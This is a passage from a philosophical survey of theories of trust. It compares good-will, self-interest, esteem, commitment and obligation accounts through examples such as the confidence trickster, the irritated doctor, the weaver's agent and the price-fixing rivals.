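Jones's second condition does not obviously rule out the trickster. He expects the stranger to be moved favourably by the thought that he is depending on her, because the trick works only if she is. Matthew Bennett (2021), in *Demoralising Trust*, accordingly describes the trickster as meeting some of these theories' definitions of trust. To exclude the trickster, Zac Cogley says that a trustor believes the other person *owes* her good will, a belief the trickster lacks.

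Holton's own remedy is to look at the trustor. The trickster lacks the attitude of holding someone answerable, which Holton calls the participant stance. If the stranger keeps her money, the trickster may curse his luck, but he would have to be very confused to feel betrayed. On this account, a trustor does not have to ascribe any particular motive to the person trusted.

This allows trust in people with mixed motives, such as the ambitious Brett. It also allows people to trust without predicting success. Holton describes a drama class exercise in which someone closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch her. She may have no settled belief that they will, and it feels to her as if she decides to trust them when she decides to fall.

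But the participant stance doesn't explain why feeling betrayed seems fitting when a friend breaks a confidence and absurd when a stranger refuses to be swindled. Baier can say that only the friend was relied on in good faith for his good will. McLeod can say that the friend fell short of a moral standard, and others can say that he had an obligation. Each answer brings back an assumption about what the trustee is supposed to respond to. Holton could give no answer and treat the stance as basic, but then he would have described the difference between the two cases without explaining it.

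*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a further puzzle for Baier and Holton, who both treat trust as a kind of reliance. The paper argues that people rely on others for practical reasons, but that trust does not respond to such reasons. Someone who has to catch the last bus has an excellent reason to rely on the driver, but her need to get home does not make the driver more worthy of trust. Holton would presumably answer by citing the drama class, where the decision to trust seems as practical as any other. The puzzle is strongest for those who agree with Hieronymi that trust adopted for its usefulness is less than full trust.

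### The irritated doctor

Onora O'Neill gives the standard case against requiring good will. A patient knows that her doctor finds her irritating, but she still trusts him to use proper professional judgement in treating her. Simpson takes this as a counterexample to Baier. The case is ordinary, since most people have at some time depended on a professional who did not enjoy their company.

A defender of the good will condition can reply that irritation is not ill will. The doctor may sigh when he sees the patient's name on his list and still want her to recover. Baier asked for only minimal good will, and the doctor may well have that much. The counterexample works only if he does not care about this patient at all and treats her properly because he takes pride in good medicine or thinks it his duty. If she knew this, she would probably still trust him with her treatment, but she might not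 trust him to sit with her after bad news.

The broader reply is that a doctor who acts from conscience thereby shows good will. Jones said something like this in 1996, allowing good will to rest on conscientiousness, honesty or general benevolence. This reply protects the theory from O'Neill's case but creates a serious problem. Baier introduced good will to explain how trust differs from relying on motives that are "not directed on one at all", and pride in good medicine seems to be such a motive, since the doctor would treat any other patient with the same care.

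Bennett takes further cases from Amy Mullin. I may trust a regular chess partner to be a good sport without any view about her integrity or her feelings for me. I may also trust an adversary to be pleasant to me in front of people we both know, because he respects the norms of civility, which need not be moral norms. The adversary is a harder case for Baier than the doctor, because the adversary wishes me ill. Baier could say that I only rely on his manners, but I have no better reason to say this about him than about the doctor, and she counts the very similar case of the white flag as trust.

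Defenders of the good-will condition can always dismiss a counterexample as mere reliance, and critics can insist that it is trust. Jones complains in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of her 2012 article on the subject, that philosophers' intuitions about such cases differ and nobody has a theory of which intuitions to take seriously. Simpson finds counterexamples to every proposed definition and takes them as support for his view that trust has several forms.

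### Trust between friends

Bennett argues that friendship counts against a natural conclusion from the doctor example, that trust is about norms rather than feelings. In the example of friendship, Andrea and Ben grow up together, confide in each other and count on each other in difficult times. When Andrea returns from a year abroad, Ben's tastes have changed, her jokes no longer amuse him and he has new friends. He starts to decline her invitations, and eventually the friendship ends. Bennett stipulates that Ben has done what he could to revive it and has explained his change of heart honestly and kindly.

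Andrea trusted Ben to go on wanting to see her, and he has disappointed that trust. But according to Bennett, he has done nothing wrong, because keeping up the friendship out of duty would have been dishonest and patronising. If trusting Ben had meant expecting him to have moral motives, he would have fulfilled her trust, since he has been honest and considerate throughout.

One could object that Ben failed in his obligations as a friend. Bennett replies that Ben owed Andrea time and attention while they were friends, but not the friendship itself. Another objection is that Andrea should have stopped trusting Ben when he began to withdraw, and that after this she was only hoping. Bennett accepts that trusting Ben eventually became a mistake. But Andrea's earlier trust was also about the future. She took it for granted that he would still care about her in later years and planned accordingly,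 so her trust had been disappointed before it became a mistake. This is plausible about close friends, though some readers may feel that Andrea confidently expected Ben's affection to last but trusted him only with things he could choose to do.

Bennett uses the case against McLeod, Jones's early view and those who say that a trustor ascribes a moral obligation. He exempts Baier because she allowed good will to come from many sources besides moral qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* also says that good will need not be a moral motive. The case rather favours the narrow reading of good will that the irritated doctor seemed to refute. Unlike a patient, who can do without her doctor's affection, Andrea counted on Ben's warm feeling for her, which then cooled, and his conscientiousness is of little use to her.

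Simpson uses love and friendship against Holton as well. A daughter may treat her father as answerable, but she seems to trust him because she knows he loves her. A two-year-old looking forward to her breakfast lacks the concepts she would need to hold him responsible for it. Holton's defenders could say that the older daughter is still ready to feel betrayed, though she never has occasion to notice it. They could also count hurt feelings as a reactive attitude, which would cover Andrea. But if any hurt is enough, the participant stance no longer separates betrayal from disappointment, which was one of its main attractions. The two-year-old remains a problem either way, and a defender may have to say that her trust is of a more basic kind.

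### Jones's revision

Jones eventually gave up the good-will account because she thought it faced a dilemma. If good will means friendly feeling, the account is far too restrictive. If it also includes honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes a "meaningless catch all" for any positive motive, including those that have nothing to do with the trustor. She did not think it would help to require only the absence of ill will, because a trustworthy person can sometimes bear ill will. Someone may spend a frustrating morning snarling at everyone and still do what others are counting on her to do.

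Jones's later account concerns how the trustee reasons. A person is trustworthy towards someone, in some area, if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that he is counting on her as a *compelling* reason to act, one that is not easily outweighed but need not override everything else. She may take this fact so seriously out of friendship or professional conscience, and Jones thinks the underlying explanation need not be the same for everyone.

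Fear does not pass this test. A frightened man may pay close attention to what someone expects of him, but only to avoid punishment. If he learns that nobody will punish him this time, her dependence on him gives him no reason to do it. Jones treats anger, hatred and indifference the same way. She can also explain why good will seemed necessary. Responding to someone's dependence already shows that person some good will, and the mistake was to look for good will as a separate motive behind the response.

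Besides appealing to cases, Jones supports this by asking what we need the word "trustworthy" for. She argues that if it applied to anyone who will do what they are relied on to do, whether from fear, habit, vanity or virtue, trustworthy people would have nothing in common, and nobody could say how to encourage trustworthiness. People do encourage it, for example by pointing out to children that others are counting on them. They can do this because human beings, unlike rivers and alarm clocks, can recognise that someone depends on them and take this into account in deciding what to do. This seems a better reason for restricting the trustee's motives than the bare intuition that reliance on fear is not trust. But it shows only that the restricted concept is useful, and people may have other uses for the word. The oligarch who has to raise her prices first also needs to know whom she can trust,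 and a wider concept would serve her better.

The revision deals well with O'Neill's doctor, who can take his patient's dependence very seriously while wishing she would go to someone else. The trickster is a harder case because he is counting on the stranger to respond to his apparent need. Jones would still need something on the trustor's side to explain why the trickster does not trust the stranger, and Holton's stance might provide it.

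Friendship again raises a difficulty. Suppose Ben comes to dinner after all, but Andrea discovers that he came only because he knew she was counting on him. He has responded to her dependence as Jones and Faulkner would wish, but Andrea may be more hurt than if he had stayed at home. The man waiting for his drink resented his friend for not being moved by the fact that he was waiting, whereas Andrea wants Ben to be moved by something other than her dependence on him. The motive a trustor may reasonably expect seems to depend on the relationship and on what she is trusting the other person to do.

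### What the counterexamples defeat

The trickster example shows only that counting on someone's good motive is not enough for trust. It refutes none of the four claims that "trust requires a good motive" can express, because those claims make a good motive necessary, each in a different way, but not sufficient.

The irritated doctor is a stronger counterexample. If a good motive means friendly concern for the trustor, his patient trusts him without ascribing that motive to him, so the concept claim is false. Her trust is reasonable even though her evidence suggests that he lacks the motive, so the evidence claim is false. Her trust is also well placed, because he treats her properly, so the success claim is false. If a good motive means a moral motive instead, the chess partner and the civil adversary are counterexamples to the same three claims. Someone could resist all three conclusions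 by denying that these are cases of trust, but would then have to deny that much of what people ordinarily call trust is trust.

Weaker requirements may withstand the counterexamples. Baier wrote that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, *or at least* no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The doctor's patient might meet the second condition, though someone who trusts a civil adversary does not. The doctor example is also consistent with Jones's later requirement that the trustee treat the trustor's dependence as a reason. But that requirement is much weaker than what most people would mean by a good motive.

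The doctor is not a counterexample to the parallel claims about good character either. He has a stable disposition to value good medicine and the competence to act on it, which is all that Simpson's minimal definition requires. A patient who trusts him despite his irritation may be relying on that disposition and competence. A counterexample would need a trustee who lacks even this minimal good character, and the price-fixing rivals are better candidates.

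The counterexamples do not refute the prevalence claim, because they show that there are exceptions but not how many. Bennett accepts that people sometimes trust others because of their moral qualities. McLeod offered moral integrity as the motive in *prototypical* trust relations, so the cases of the irritated doctor and the chess partner count against her view only if such relations are prototypical too.

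## Self-interest and the wish for esteem as grounds for trust

People often do what others count on them to do because it is in their interest, or because they want others to think well of them. Neither motive is especially good or especially bad. If these motives can make trust rational, a trustor needs some idea of what moves the trustee, but she need not admire anything about him. Russell Hardin, a political scientist, based his account of trust on self-interest. Philip Pettit has argued that the wish for esteem can also make people reliable, even when a trustor has little reason to think them virtuous.

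### Encapsulated interest

Hardin thinks I commonly trust you because you want our relationship to continue, which gives you your own interest in taking my interests seriously. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the definition from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". A greengrocer who wants a customer to come back next week has a reason to care whether the apples she sells him are bruised. She doesn't have to like him, and if he moves away she no longer has this reason.

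On Hardin's account, trust requires more than interests that happen to coincide. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision, and each can predict that the other will keep to his own side. But neither values a relationship with the other, so this is not trust in Hardin's sense. *The practice of trust* traces this kind of view to Diego Gambetta's definition of trust, which is broader. For Gambetta, I trust someone when I think he will probably help me, or at least not harm me, and the probability is high enough for me to consider cooperating with him. Hardin adds that the probability must be high because the other person values a relationship with me.

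*From Trust to Trustworthiness* describes Hardin as holding that to trust someone is just to believe that they are trustworthy, and that only evidence of their trustworthiness can make this belief rational. On this view, someone who trusts because trusting would be useful makes the same kind of mistake as someone who accepts Pascal's wager and believes in God for the sake of the reward. Interests can supply the required evidence more easily than character can, since Hardin thinks that good character is hard to know, and a trustor can often see what another person stands to gain.

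The ambitious Brett, who drives Aisha's children home because she sits on his promotion committee, fits the account well. He wants to stay on good terms with her until the committee votes, so he has reason to care whether her children get home. That reason ends with the vote, so if Aisha knows the date, she knows when to arrange another way home for them.

Hardin illustrates his view with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel looks after a large sum of army money. After each audit he secretly lends it to a merchant named Trifonov, who trades with it and returns it along with a present. The loans are irregular, so neither man can take the other to court, but the arrangement works for years. Then the army replaces the colonel. He asks for the last loan back, and Trifonov replies that he never received any money from him.

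### When keeping faith pays

An example shows why Trifonov paid for so long and then stopped. Suppose a weaver sends cloth every month to an agent in a distant city, who sells it for 100 and keeps a commission of 20. He could keep the whole 100, but then she would never send him more cloth.

The agent cares somewhat less about money next month than about money now. Let d be the factor by which he discounts each later month, so that a commission of 20 is worth 20d to him if he has to wait one month for it and 20d² if he has to wait two. If he always keeps faith, his commissions are worth

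20 + 20d + 20d² + … = 20/(1 − d).

Betrayal is worth 100, so he keeps faith if 20/(1 − d) is at least 100, that is, if d is at least 0.8. An agent whose d is 0.9 values the continuing business at 200 and will not give it up for 100, while one whose d is 0.7 values it at about 67 and keeps the money.

The factor d can reflect the agent's doubt that the business will last as well as his impatience. Suppose he discounts next month's money by a factor of 0.95 and sees a one in five chance each month that the weaver will retire. His overall d is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is too low. The same man might have been safe to deal with when she was younger.

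Now suppose the weaver sends him a piece of cloth that sells for 300, while his commission is still 20. He will pay her only if 20/(1 − d) is at least 300, which requires a d of at least about 0.93. The patient agent, whose d is 0.9, will therefore keep the money, even though he has dealt honestly with her for years. His record was good evidence that he would pay her when he could keep 100, but poor evidence that he would do so when he could keep 300.

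The agent is also more tempted to steal if the weaver might not find out, as when he could say that thieves broke into his warehouse. If his d is 0.9, his future commissions are worth 180 to him now, and stealing this month's proceeds would bring him 80 more than his commission. He gains by stealing if the chance that she finds out is below 80/180, or about 44 per cent.

The incentive disappears in a month that the agent knows to be the last. He can have 20 or 100, and his choice will not affect later business. If the weaver realises this, she will not send any cloth that month. But then he has no reason to be honest in the month before either, because he will get no more cloth however he behaves. If both of them reason this way back to the beginning of the arrangement, she never sends him any cloth. Trifonov's arrangement with the colonel could last because neither of them knew when the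 army would end it.

### What self-interest leaves unexplained

Simpson (2013), in *Trustworthiness and Moral Character*, replies that self-interest cannot by itself explain many socially important kinds of trustworthiness. Some people remain trustworthy even when a relationship is about to end, when nobody will punish a betrayal, or when a single betrayal would bring a very large gain. Simpson thinks moral character is a plausible explanation of some of these cases.

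Hardin could accept all the calculations about the weaver's agent without giving up his view. He could say that the weaver should not trust her agent with the wedding cloth, just as the colonel should not have trusted Trifonov once his own post was in danger. Simpson's argument also requires that some people keep faith when it is not in their interest. A dying woman might give a neighbour a valuable ring and ask him to pass it on to her daughter, who lives abroad and does not know the ring exists. Her relationship with the neighbour will soon be over, nobody else will know about the request, and the ring is worth more than any favour she has done him. Many people would still send the ring, and it does not seem foolish for a dying person to ask this of a decent neighbour.

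A defender of Hardin can look for hidden interests. The neighbour may worry that the woman told someone else, or that the daughter will find a photograph of her mother wearing the ring. Such worries could explain any single case, but they are less convincing as an explanation of everyone who keeps such promises, because some of these people would have to greatly overestimate the risk of discovery. Even if interest does not explain what the neighbour does, his character may not explain it either. He may have loved the woman, or he may be afraid of her ghost. Love is a good motive, but it does not show good character, since a man can love one neighbour and cheat the rest. Simpson is suitably cautious here, and claims only that character plausibly explains *some* important cases.

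Hardin and Simpson may also disagree less than it seems. Hardin claims that the interest in a continuing relationship explains *most* trustworthiness. Simpson denies that it explains *many socially important* kinds. Both could be right, because most of the trust in an ordinary week might concern shops, colleagues and regular customers, while trust in executors, nurses on night shifts and departing soldiers is less frequent and matters more. Simpson is more convincing about executors, nurses and soldiers, but those cases do not show that the greengrocer's customer needs to think about the greengrocer's character.

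Character can help even where interest seems to be enough. If the weaver knows that the business will end in a year, she has reason to deal with an agent who would be honest in the last month, and he will earn twelve commissions. A purely self-interested agent earns nothing, because she can foresee what he will do. Good character can therefore be profitable, but a selfish agent cannot obtain the profit simply by wanting it, since he will still prefer 100 to 20 when the last month comes.

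### Trust as a sign of esteem

In his 1995 article *The Cunning of Trust*, Pettit describes a motive that trust itself can activate. He accepts that people are often trustworthy out of loyalty, virtue or prudence (which includes the interests Hardin describes). But he thinks a trustor can sometimes reasonably rely on a person even when she has found none of these in them.

In his explanation, trusting someone shows a good opinion of them. Suppose Aisha asks Brett, in front of other parents, to take her children home. Parents do not usually hand their children to someone they think unreliable, so her request indicates to everyone present that she thinks well of him. It is better evidence of her opinion than a compliment, because she is putting something at risk. Most people enjoy being thought well of and dislike losing that good opinion. Brett will lose it if he leaves the children at the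 gate, so her request gives him a new reason to take them home. Aisha can foresee this, which gives her a reason to rely on him even if she knows little about his character.

On this account, trust is cunning because it puts a not very admirable trait to good use. A virtuous person keeps his word because he gave it, and would do so even if nobody were looking, whereas Brett keeps his because he wants to look virtuous. Pettit calls people like Brett *trust-responsive*, to distinguish them from people who were already trustworthy.

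In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, Pettit (2004) allows that trust can rest on a belief that someone is trustworthy, a belief that he seeks esteem, or both. On either basis, the trustor may expect her visible reliance to give him an additional reason to prove reliable. But Pettit doubts that either belief can make trust rational between people who know each other only through the internet. Someone who can change names there has little to fear from a bad opinion of the old one.

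The wish for esteem can keep the weaver's agent honest when commissions alone would not. Suppose his d is 0.7, which is too low for commissions to be enough, and her good opinion is worth another 10 to him in every month he has it. Staying honest is now worth 30/(1 − 0.7), or 100, which is just enough. Esteem may also matter after the business has ended. If he stopped caring what she thought of him once she stopped trading, her opinion would have to be worth 80 to him in the last month to outweigh the theft. If he went on caring for the rest of his life, 24 a month would be enough. Pettit's account can therefore explain some trustworthiness that Hardin's cannot, without appealing to virtue.

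The wish for esteem does not deter secret betrayals, however. Someone who wants esteem has a reason to *appear* to deserve trust, so he has a reason to be honest only where others would notice dishonesty. The agent who invents a burglary keeps both the money and the weaver's good opinion, and may get her sympathy as well. The neighbour with the ring would not lose anyone's good opinion either. The motive Pettit describes is therefore a poor substitute for character in the situations Simpson emphasises, unless the trustee also cares what he would think of himself.

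A further difficulty arises if the trustee understands the mechanism. Suppose Brett learns that Aisha thinks he is vain and asked him in public because vain people like an audience. He can no longer take her request as a sign of her good opinion, and he may well resent it. So a trustor who relies only on the other person's wish for esteem may have to hide her reasons, which brings her close to the manipulation that Simpson contrasts with trust. She avoids this problem if she thinks reasonably well of the trustee, or at least thinks he could come to deserve her good opinion.

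### How trust can produce what it counts on

Pettit later developed this last possibility with Victoria McGeer in *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017). They argue that a person's ability to respond to someone's reliance depends partly on how others treat him. When Aisha makes it plain that she is counting on Brett, she gives him a reason to collect the children and makes it easier for him to see that reason and act on it. He knows what she expects and that she thinks him capable of it, and he can imagine having to explain himself to her if he fails.

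A teenager who has never looked after anyone may become more careful on the first evening that his parents leave him in charge of his sister. Their trust could have this effect only because he already had some capacity for care, but he might not have used it if they had hired a babysitter for them both. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* suggests that the concept of trustworthiness has a similar effect. Some people shape their behaviour to fit the concept because they have the word and know what it requires.

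The later theory improves on the earlier mechanism because the trustor has nothing to hide. The parents can tell their son that they are leaving him in charge partly so that he will learn to be responsible, and he may try harder as a result. His motive may also change from wanting only to keep his parents' good opinion to caring directly that his sister depends on him. He would then be close to what Jones calls trustworthy, though she thinks his original motive insufficient.

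As with the hopeful trust that McGeer defends, the trustor needs some evidence of how this particular person is likely to respond, and she can easily be wrong. Some people exploit the trust placed in them, and a swindler is especially dangerous to a victim who hopes to improve him.

### The thief at the till

Holton's shopkeeper has to judge how an employee convicted of petty theft will respond if she trusts him with the till. Holton thinks the shopkeeper can decide to trust him without believing that he is trustworthy, perhaps because she thinks this is the best way to bring him back into the moral community. According to *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, when she leaves him in charge of the till, she shows that she trusts him to be honest and does not merely rely on him.

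Suppose a free afternoon is worth 40 to her and a theft would cost her 200. Judging only by the conviction and the general record of such employees, she sees a 70 per cent chance that he will leave the money alone. Her expected loss from theft is then 60, so she should stay in the shop. But suppose she also has reason to think that trusting him openly would raise the chance to 85 per cent, perhaps because he was moved when she offered him the job. Her expected loss falls to 30, so she can take the afternoon off.

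Her decision goes against the evidence about his character, but not against her total evidence, which includes how he responds to people who trust him. The conviction still lowers the probability she starts from, and if he had robbed three previous employers who tried the same thing, she would have no good reason to expect a different result. The less she knows about how he responds to trust, the more her decision resembles a gamble, even if a generous one.

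Hardin's account may support her too. A man with a recent conviction will probably find it hard to get another job, so he has more to lose than an employee whom any shop would hire. If he understands this, his bad record gives him an unusually strong interest in keeping her confidence. Her evidence of his bad character could therefore be part of good evidence that he will be honest with her.

If the shopkeeper instead expects the employee to steal and trusts him only because she wants to give him a chance, Hardin would say that her trust is irrational, since she has no evidence for it. Jones distinguishes whether trust *fits* the trustee from whether the trustor is justified in trusting all things considered, and leaves open whether people can be justified in trusting someone untrustworthy. If the employee steals, the shopkeeper's trust did not fit him, but she may still have had a good moral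 reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether she could trust him at all, because people may be unable to will themselves to trust without any evidence of trustworthiness. She can decide to hand over the till, but it is less clear whether she can also decide to have the attitude that normally goes with it, especially if she keeps worrying that he will steal.

The shopkeeper does not need to believe that her employee has a good character to trust him rationally. It is enough that he wants to keep his job or her good opinion, or that he can live up to her trust. She does need some view about what motivates him, so the example counts against requiring good character but leaves open whether she could trust him rationally without evidence about his motives.

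### The price-fixing rivals

The shopkeeper at least hopes for something good from her employee, but Simpson's price-fixing oligarchs hope only to make money. No court will enforce their agreement, because it is illegal. If each oligarch gains 20 a month from high prices and could gain 100 once by undercutting the rest, he is in the same position as the weaver's agent and will keep to the agreement if he is patient enough.

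Philosophers who call self-interested cooperation mere reliance rather than trust can point to how easily it breaks down. Competition authorities in many countries offer immunity to the first cartel member who confesses. This raises the reward for betrayal and makes it more likely that another member will confess, so a rival who was safe to rely on last month may not be now. The same offer might have little effect if the cartel's members were devoted friends. Someone who knows that her partners will desert her as soon as their incentives change is apparently relying on those incentives rather than trusting her partners.

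This is a good reason to call her trust fragile, but fragile trust can still be trust. Aisha's trust in the ambitious Brett will not last beyond the vote, and many friendships would not survive a large enough temptation. The oligarchs' bad aims do not rule out trust between them either. Jones observes that trustworthiness can serve bad ends as easily as good ones, and that we may sometimes have a duty to break up trust between people who use it to harm others. We could have no such duty if wrongdoers could not trust one another.

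A more serious objection concerns betrayal. If I trust you only because I have calculated that honesty is in your interest, and you cheat me because it no longer is, you have behaved just as I should have expected. I was wrong about your incentives, so it seems that I should be annoyed with myself. On this view, Hardin has explained when it is reasonable to *rely* on people but has left out the normative expectation that distinguishes trust from reliance. Pettit faces a similar objection, because a man who helps me in order to keep my good opinion of him takes account of that opinion but may be indifferent to me.

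But the colonel surely felt betrayed by Trifonov, although he had dealt with him for profit and knew that Trifonov did the same. He *expected* the money back because Trifonov wanted further loans, but he *held Trifonov to* returning it because Trifonov had taken it on that understanding. These two grounds can differ, so an account of the first need not be an account of the second. The objection is therefore effective against Hardin's claim that to trust someone just is to believe that they are trustworthy in his sense, but much less effective against the claim that encapsulated interest can make trust rational. A trustor may regard the other person as answerable to her even if her confidence in him rests entirely on his self-interest.

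Simpson makes a different complaint about purely calculating people, using the example of a consistent egoist who helps others only when it benefits her. He grants that she can rely on others in a trusting way, without force or deceit, because she gets better results by depending on their word. But he thinks that she lives among other people without really living *with* them, and that an account of trust must be inadequate if she could endorse everything it says about the value of trust. This is persuasive about marriage and friendship, where people want more from each other than results. But it gives no reason to deny that the egoist trusts, or that her trust is rational. She lacks the part of trust's value that consists in respect for the other person and attachment to him.

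The oligarchs could also cooperate by mere prediction, without ever speaking, if each watched the others' prices and raised her own when she expected them to follow. They would then resemble the share traders whom Jones describes, who try to anticipate what everyone else will do while going about their own business. A trader may lose a fortune if the others sell, but he does not count on them to be moved by his dependence on them, and he has no complaint against them if they sell. An oligarch who raised her prices on a guess would be in the same position. If she raised them because the others had agreed to follow, and they did not, she could accuse them of breaking their word. The incentives might be identical in the two cases, so self-interest cannot explain why she has been betrayed in one and has only guessed wrongly in the other.

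## Commitments, obligations and roles as grounds for trust

Several philosophers hold that a trustee who lets the trustor down can betray him, and not just prove his guess wrong, because of what the trustee has undertaken to do, what she owes him, or what people expect of someone in her role. Their accounts keep the normative expectation that separates trust from prediction, but most leave the trustee's motive open. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, asks whether a trustee must have a particular motive or need only reliably intend to keep her obligations or commitments. If a reliable intention is enough, Aisha can trust Brett with the school run without any view about why he does it.

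### Relying on a commitment

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katherine Hawley defines trusting someone to do something as believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. If I don't think she has that commitment, I neither trust nor distrust her to do it.

In Hawley's example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and I eat what he leaves. I may come to rely on his leftovers, but if he learns to judge better and I go hungry, I have no complaint against him. Now suppose we enjoy eating together, he tells me what he plans to bring tomorrow, and I say how much I am looking forward to it. Hawley thinks that, to the extent that this commits him, I can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if he brings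 nothing. His motive may be the same in both versions.

The example also shows why Hawley needs a category for neither trusting nor distrusting. Before the colleague commits himself, I do not trust him to feed me, but it would be strange to say that I distrust him. In a review of Hawley's 2019 book *How To Be Trustworthy*, Lewendon-Evans finds it distinctive that Hawley uses commitment to explain distrust, betrayal and non-reliance, which philosophers have discussed less than trust.

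A commitment can support trust even without good will. Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, describes a Christian who vows to help a beggar when he is in need. She feels no good will towards him and thinks of charity as her duty. The beggar knows this and can still trust her. If she later turns him away, she betrays him, because she led him to believe that he could count on her. Duty is at least a respectable motive, but Kelsall also describes a politician who promises to legalise gay marriage only because the promise will improve her reputation. If she abandons it after the election, her voters can complain of betrayal, not just disappointment.

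Hawley's definition of distrust seems too wide. Suppose Brett has agreed to bring the children home, but Aisha has an unexpected afternoon off and will be at the school gate anyway. She believes he has a commitment and isn't relying on him to meet it, so she fits the definition, yet she may have complete confidence in him. Hawley needs to add something, perhaps that distrust involves declining to rely on someone because one doubts him. Kelsall (2024) takes a more radical line in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, rejecting the usual assumption that trust is a form of reliance. On such a view, Aisha could presumably still trust Brett on an afternoon when she doesn't need him.

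### What the trustor thinks she is owed

Philip Nickel (2007) argues in *Trust and Obligation-Ascription* that when we trust someone to do something, we ascribe to them an obligation to do it. On his account, if Aisha trusts Brett to collect the children, she requires it of him and would think it appropriate to blame him if he failed.

Nickel therefore calls trust a moral attitude, but he thinks its grounds need not be moral. People with no moral scruples can trust one another for amoral reasons, and a trustor can rely on a prediction alone. Dostoevsky's lieutenant colonel, who relied on Trifonov's self-interest but held him to an obligation, fits this account.

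A person who reports someone else's trust need not agree that the obligation exists. Lars Hertzberg held that if I claim that A trusts B to do something, I must myself think that B is open to blame if he fails without an excuse. Nickel rejects this, because I can recognise someone's trust without endorsing the obligation, just as I can recognise someone's belief without sharing it.

Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, also argues that trusting someone does not require expecting them to respond to one's reliance. Here he disagrees with Jones and Faulkner. His view fits the pedestrian on the crossing, who thinks that drivers ought to stop for her but may never have wondered whether they are moved by the thought that she depends on them.

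This leaves open where the obligation comes from when nobody has promised anything. *Betraying Trust* argues that describing the trustor's attitude can't explain how someone can betray that trust, and that trust can itself create an obligation. It probably doesn't always do so, because a colleague I hardly know doesn't oblige me to be his confidant by confiding in me when I don't want him to. Whether I invited his trust, or at least showed some sign of accepting it, seems to make an important difference.

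### A disposition to fulfil obligations

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion start from the trustee instead. In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), they hold that to be trustworthy to collect the children from school is to be disposed to live up to one's obligations to collect them. On their view, someone who is trustworthy without qualification is disposed to live up to her obligations generally.

In *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) explain how trustworthiness, understood as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, can vary in degree. A person is maximally trustworthy to do something if her disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it is as strong as possible, and she is more trustworthy the closer she comes to this. The strength of the disposition is the probability that she does the thing when she has the obligation and conditions are suitable. In their example,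 Ann and George both usually wash the dishes when it is their turn. Either may neglect them during the Eurovision final, but George also neglects them when he is close to the end of a book, so he is less trustworthy than Ann. The threshold for calling someone simply "trustworthy" changes with the context; for example, we expect more of professional dishwashers than of teenagers at home.

The reference to suitable conditions keeps bad luck from counting against anyone. If I miss one lunch in ten because the authorities lock down my neighbourhood, I am no less trustworthy than a friend who makes all ten. Good luck does not count in anyone's favour either. Someone may leave her dog with George and find it well on her return, although George managed to look after it only because his parents went to great lengths to make sure he did. Simion and Willard-Kyle say her trust was not fully successful,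 because it was stronger than George's trustworthiness warranted.

This account does not specify why the trustee fulfils his obligations, so for Kelp and Simion a resentful man who always does his duty is as trustworthy as a cheerful one who does the same. Simion and Willard-Kyle contrast the account with others based on dispositions. Baier, Jones and Cogley require good will, Gambetta requires that the trustee act willingly, and Nancy Potter treats trustworthiness as a full moral virtue.

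Dong-yong Choi objects that someone who is disposed to do more than her duty seems more trustworthy than someone who does exactly her duty. Kelp and Simion reply with the example of two nurseries that have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker every Friday. Parents may prefer the nursery that gives stickers, but they have no reason to call it more trustworthy. If one nursery instead serves more fruit, Kelp and Simion agree that it may be more trustworthy. They explain that nurseries are subject to moral and social norms as well as the law, so serving healthy food is part of what a nursery owes.

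This answers the objection, but it makes obligations much less definite than the terms of an agreement. Seeing what obligations include takes judgement, so a disposition to fulfil them may have some of the appeal of good character.

### Entitlement within a relationship

In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Zac Cogley (2012) argues that trusting someone involves two beliefs. The trustor believes that she can count on the other person's good will and competence in some domain, because he will be directly and favourably moved towards her. She also believes that she is *entitled* to his good will, because they are in a relationship that has norms. The confidence trickster at the station may have the first belief, but he lacks the second.

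Cogley arrives at this by asking what betrayal feels like. Anger, sadness and disgust can accompany disappointment as well as betrayal, so the kind of emotion does not distinguish the two. He proposes that someone who feels betrayed feels one of these emotions about the rupture of an important relationship. Friends, parents and partners owe each other good will and should be moved by the fact that the other is counting on them. Cogley calls this requirement the *trust norm*. Someone who says "Aren't we friends?" to a friend who has treated her badly is reminding him of this norm.

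The entitlement alone is not enough for trust. A wife whose husband has admitted to an affair may know that he owes her fidelity and still doubt that he will be faithful. If she stops checking on him because worrying makes her miserable, or because she wants to seem cheerful in front of the children, Cogley says she is taking a gamble and does not yet trust him. A person can also trust without the entitlement. An unfaithful man may trust his partner to be faithful and feel betrayed if she is not. Cogley counts this as genuine trust but calls it unreasonable, because reasonable trust requires the relationship to be as the trustor believes it to be.

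On Cogley's account, then, the trustor has to believe that the other person will act from good will, and she thinks that he owes it to her. Lord nonetheless adopts Cogley's idea that a trustor can be entitled to consideration within a relationship, and uses it to show that trust can be rational without good character in the person trusted and, in many relationships, without evidence of any particular motive.

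### The mechanic and the bank robbers

In Lord's example, a driver trusts her regular mechanic to mend her car. She expects competent work from him *as* a mechanic, because people who take in cars for repair have a commitment to their customers. He knows that she is relying on him, and both think that he ought to take this into account. They need not have discussed it, since his role implies it. Simpson, following Pettit, uses this kind of interaction to distinguish trust from reliance. If the mechanic does a bad job, the driver still has a broken car, but he has also damaged their relationship, which is why Lord thinks she would feel betrayed.

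But a bad job is not always a betrayal. A careful mechanic may inspect the brakes properly and still miss a hairline crack. The driver would have reason to be annoyed, and perhaps to find a more skilful mechanic, but not to feel betrayed. She would have reason to feel betrayed if he charged her for new brake pads and left the old ones in. Lord's example is convincing when we imagine this second kind of failure, in which the mechanic gives no weight to what he owes the customer.

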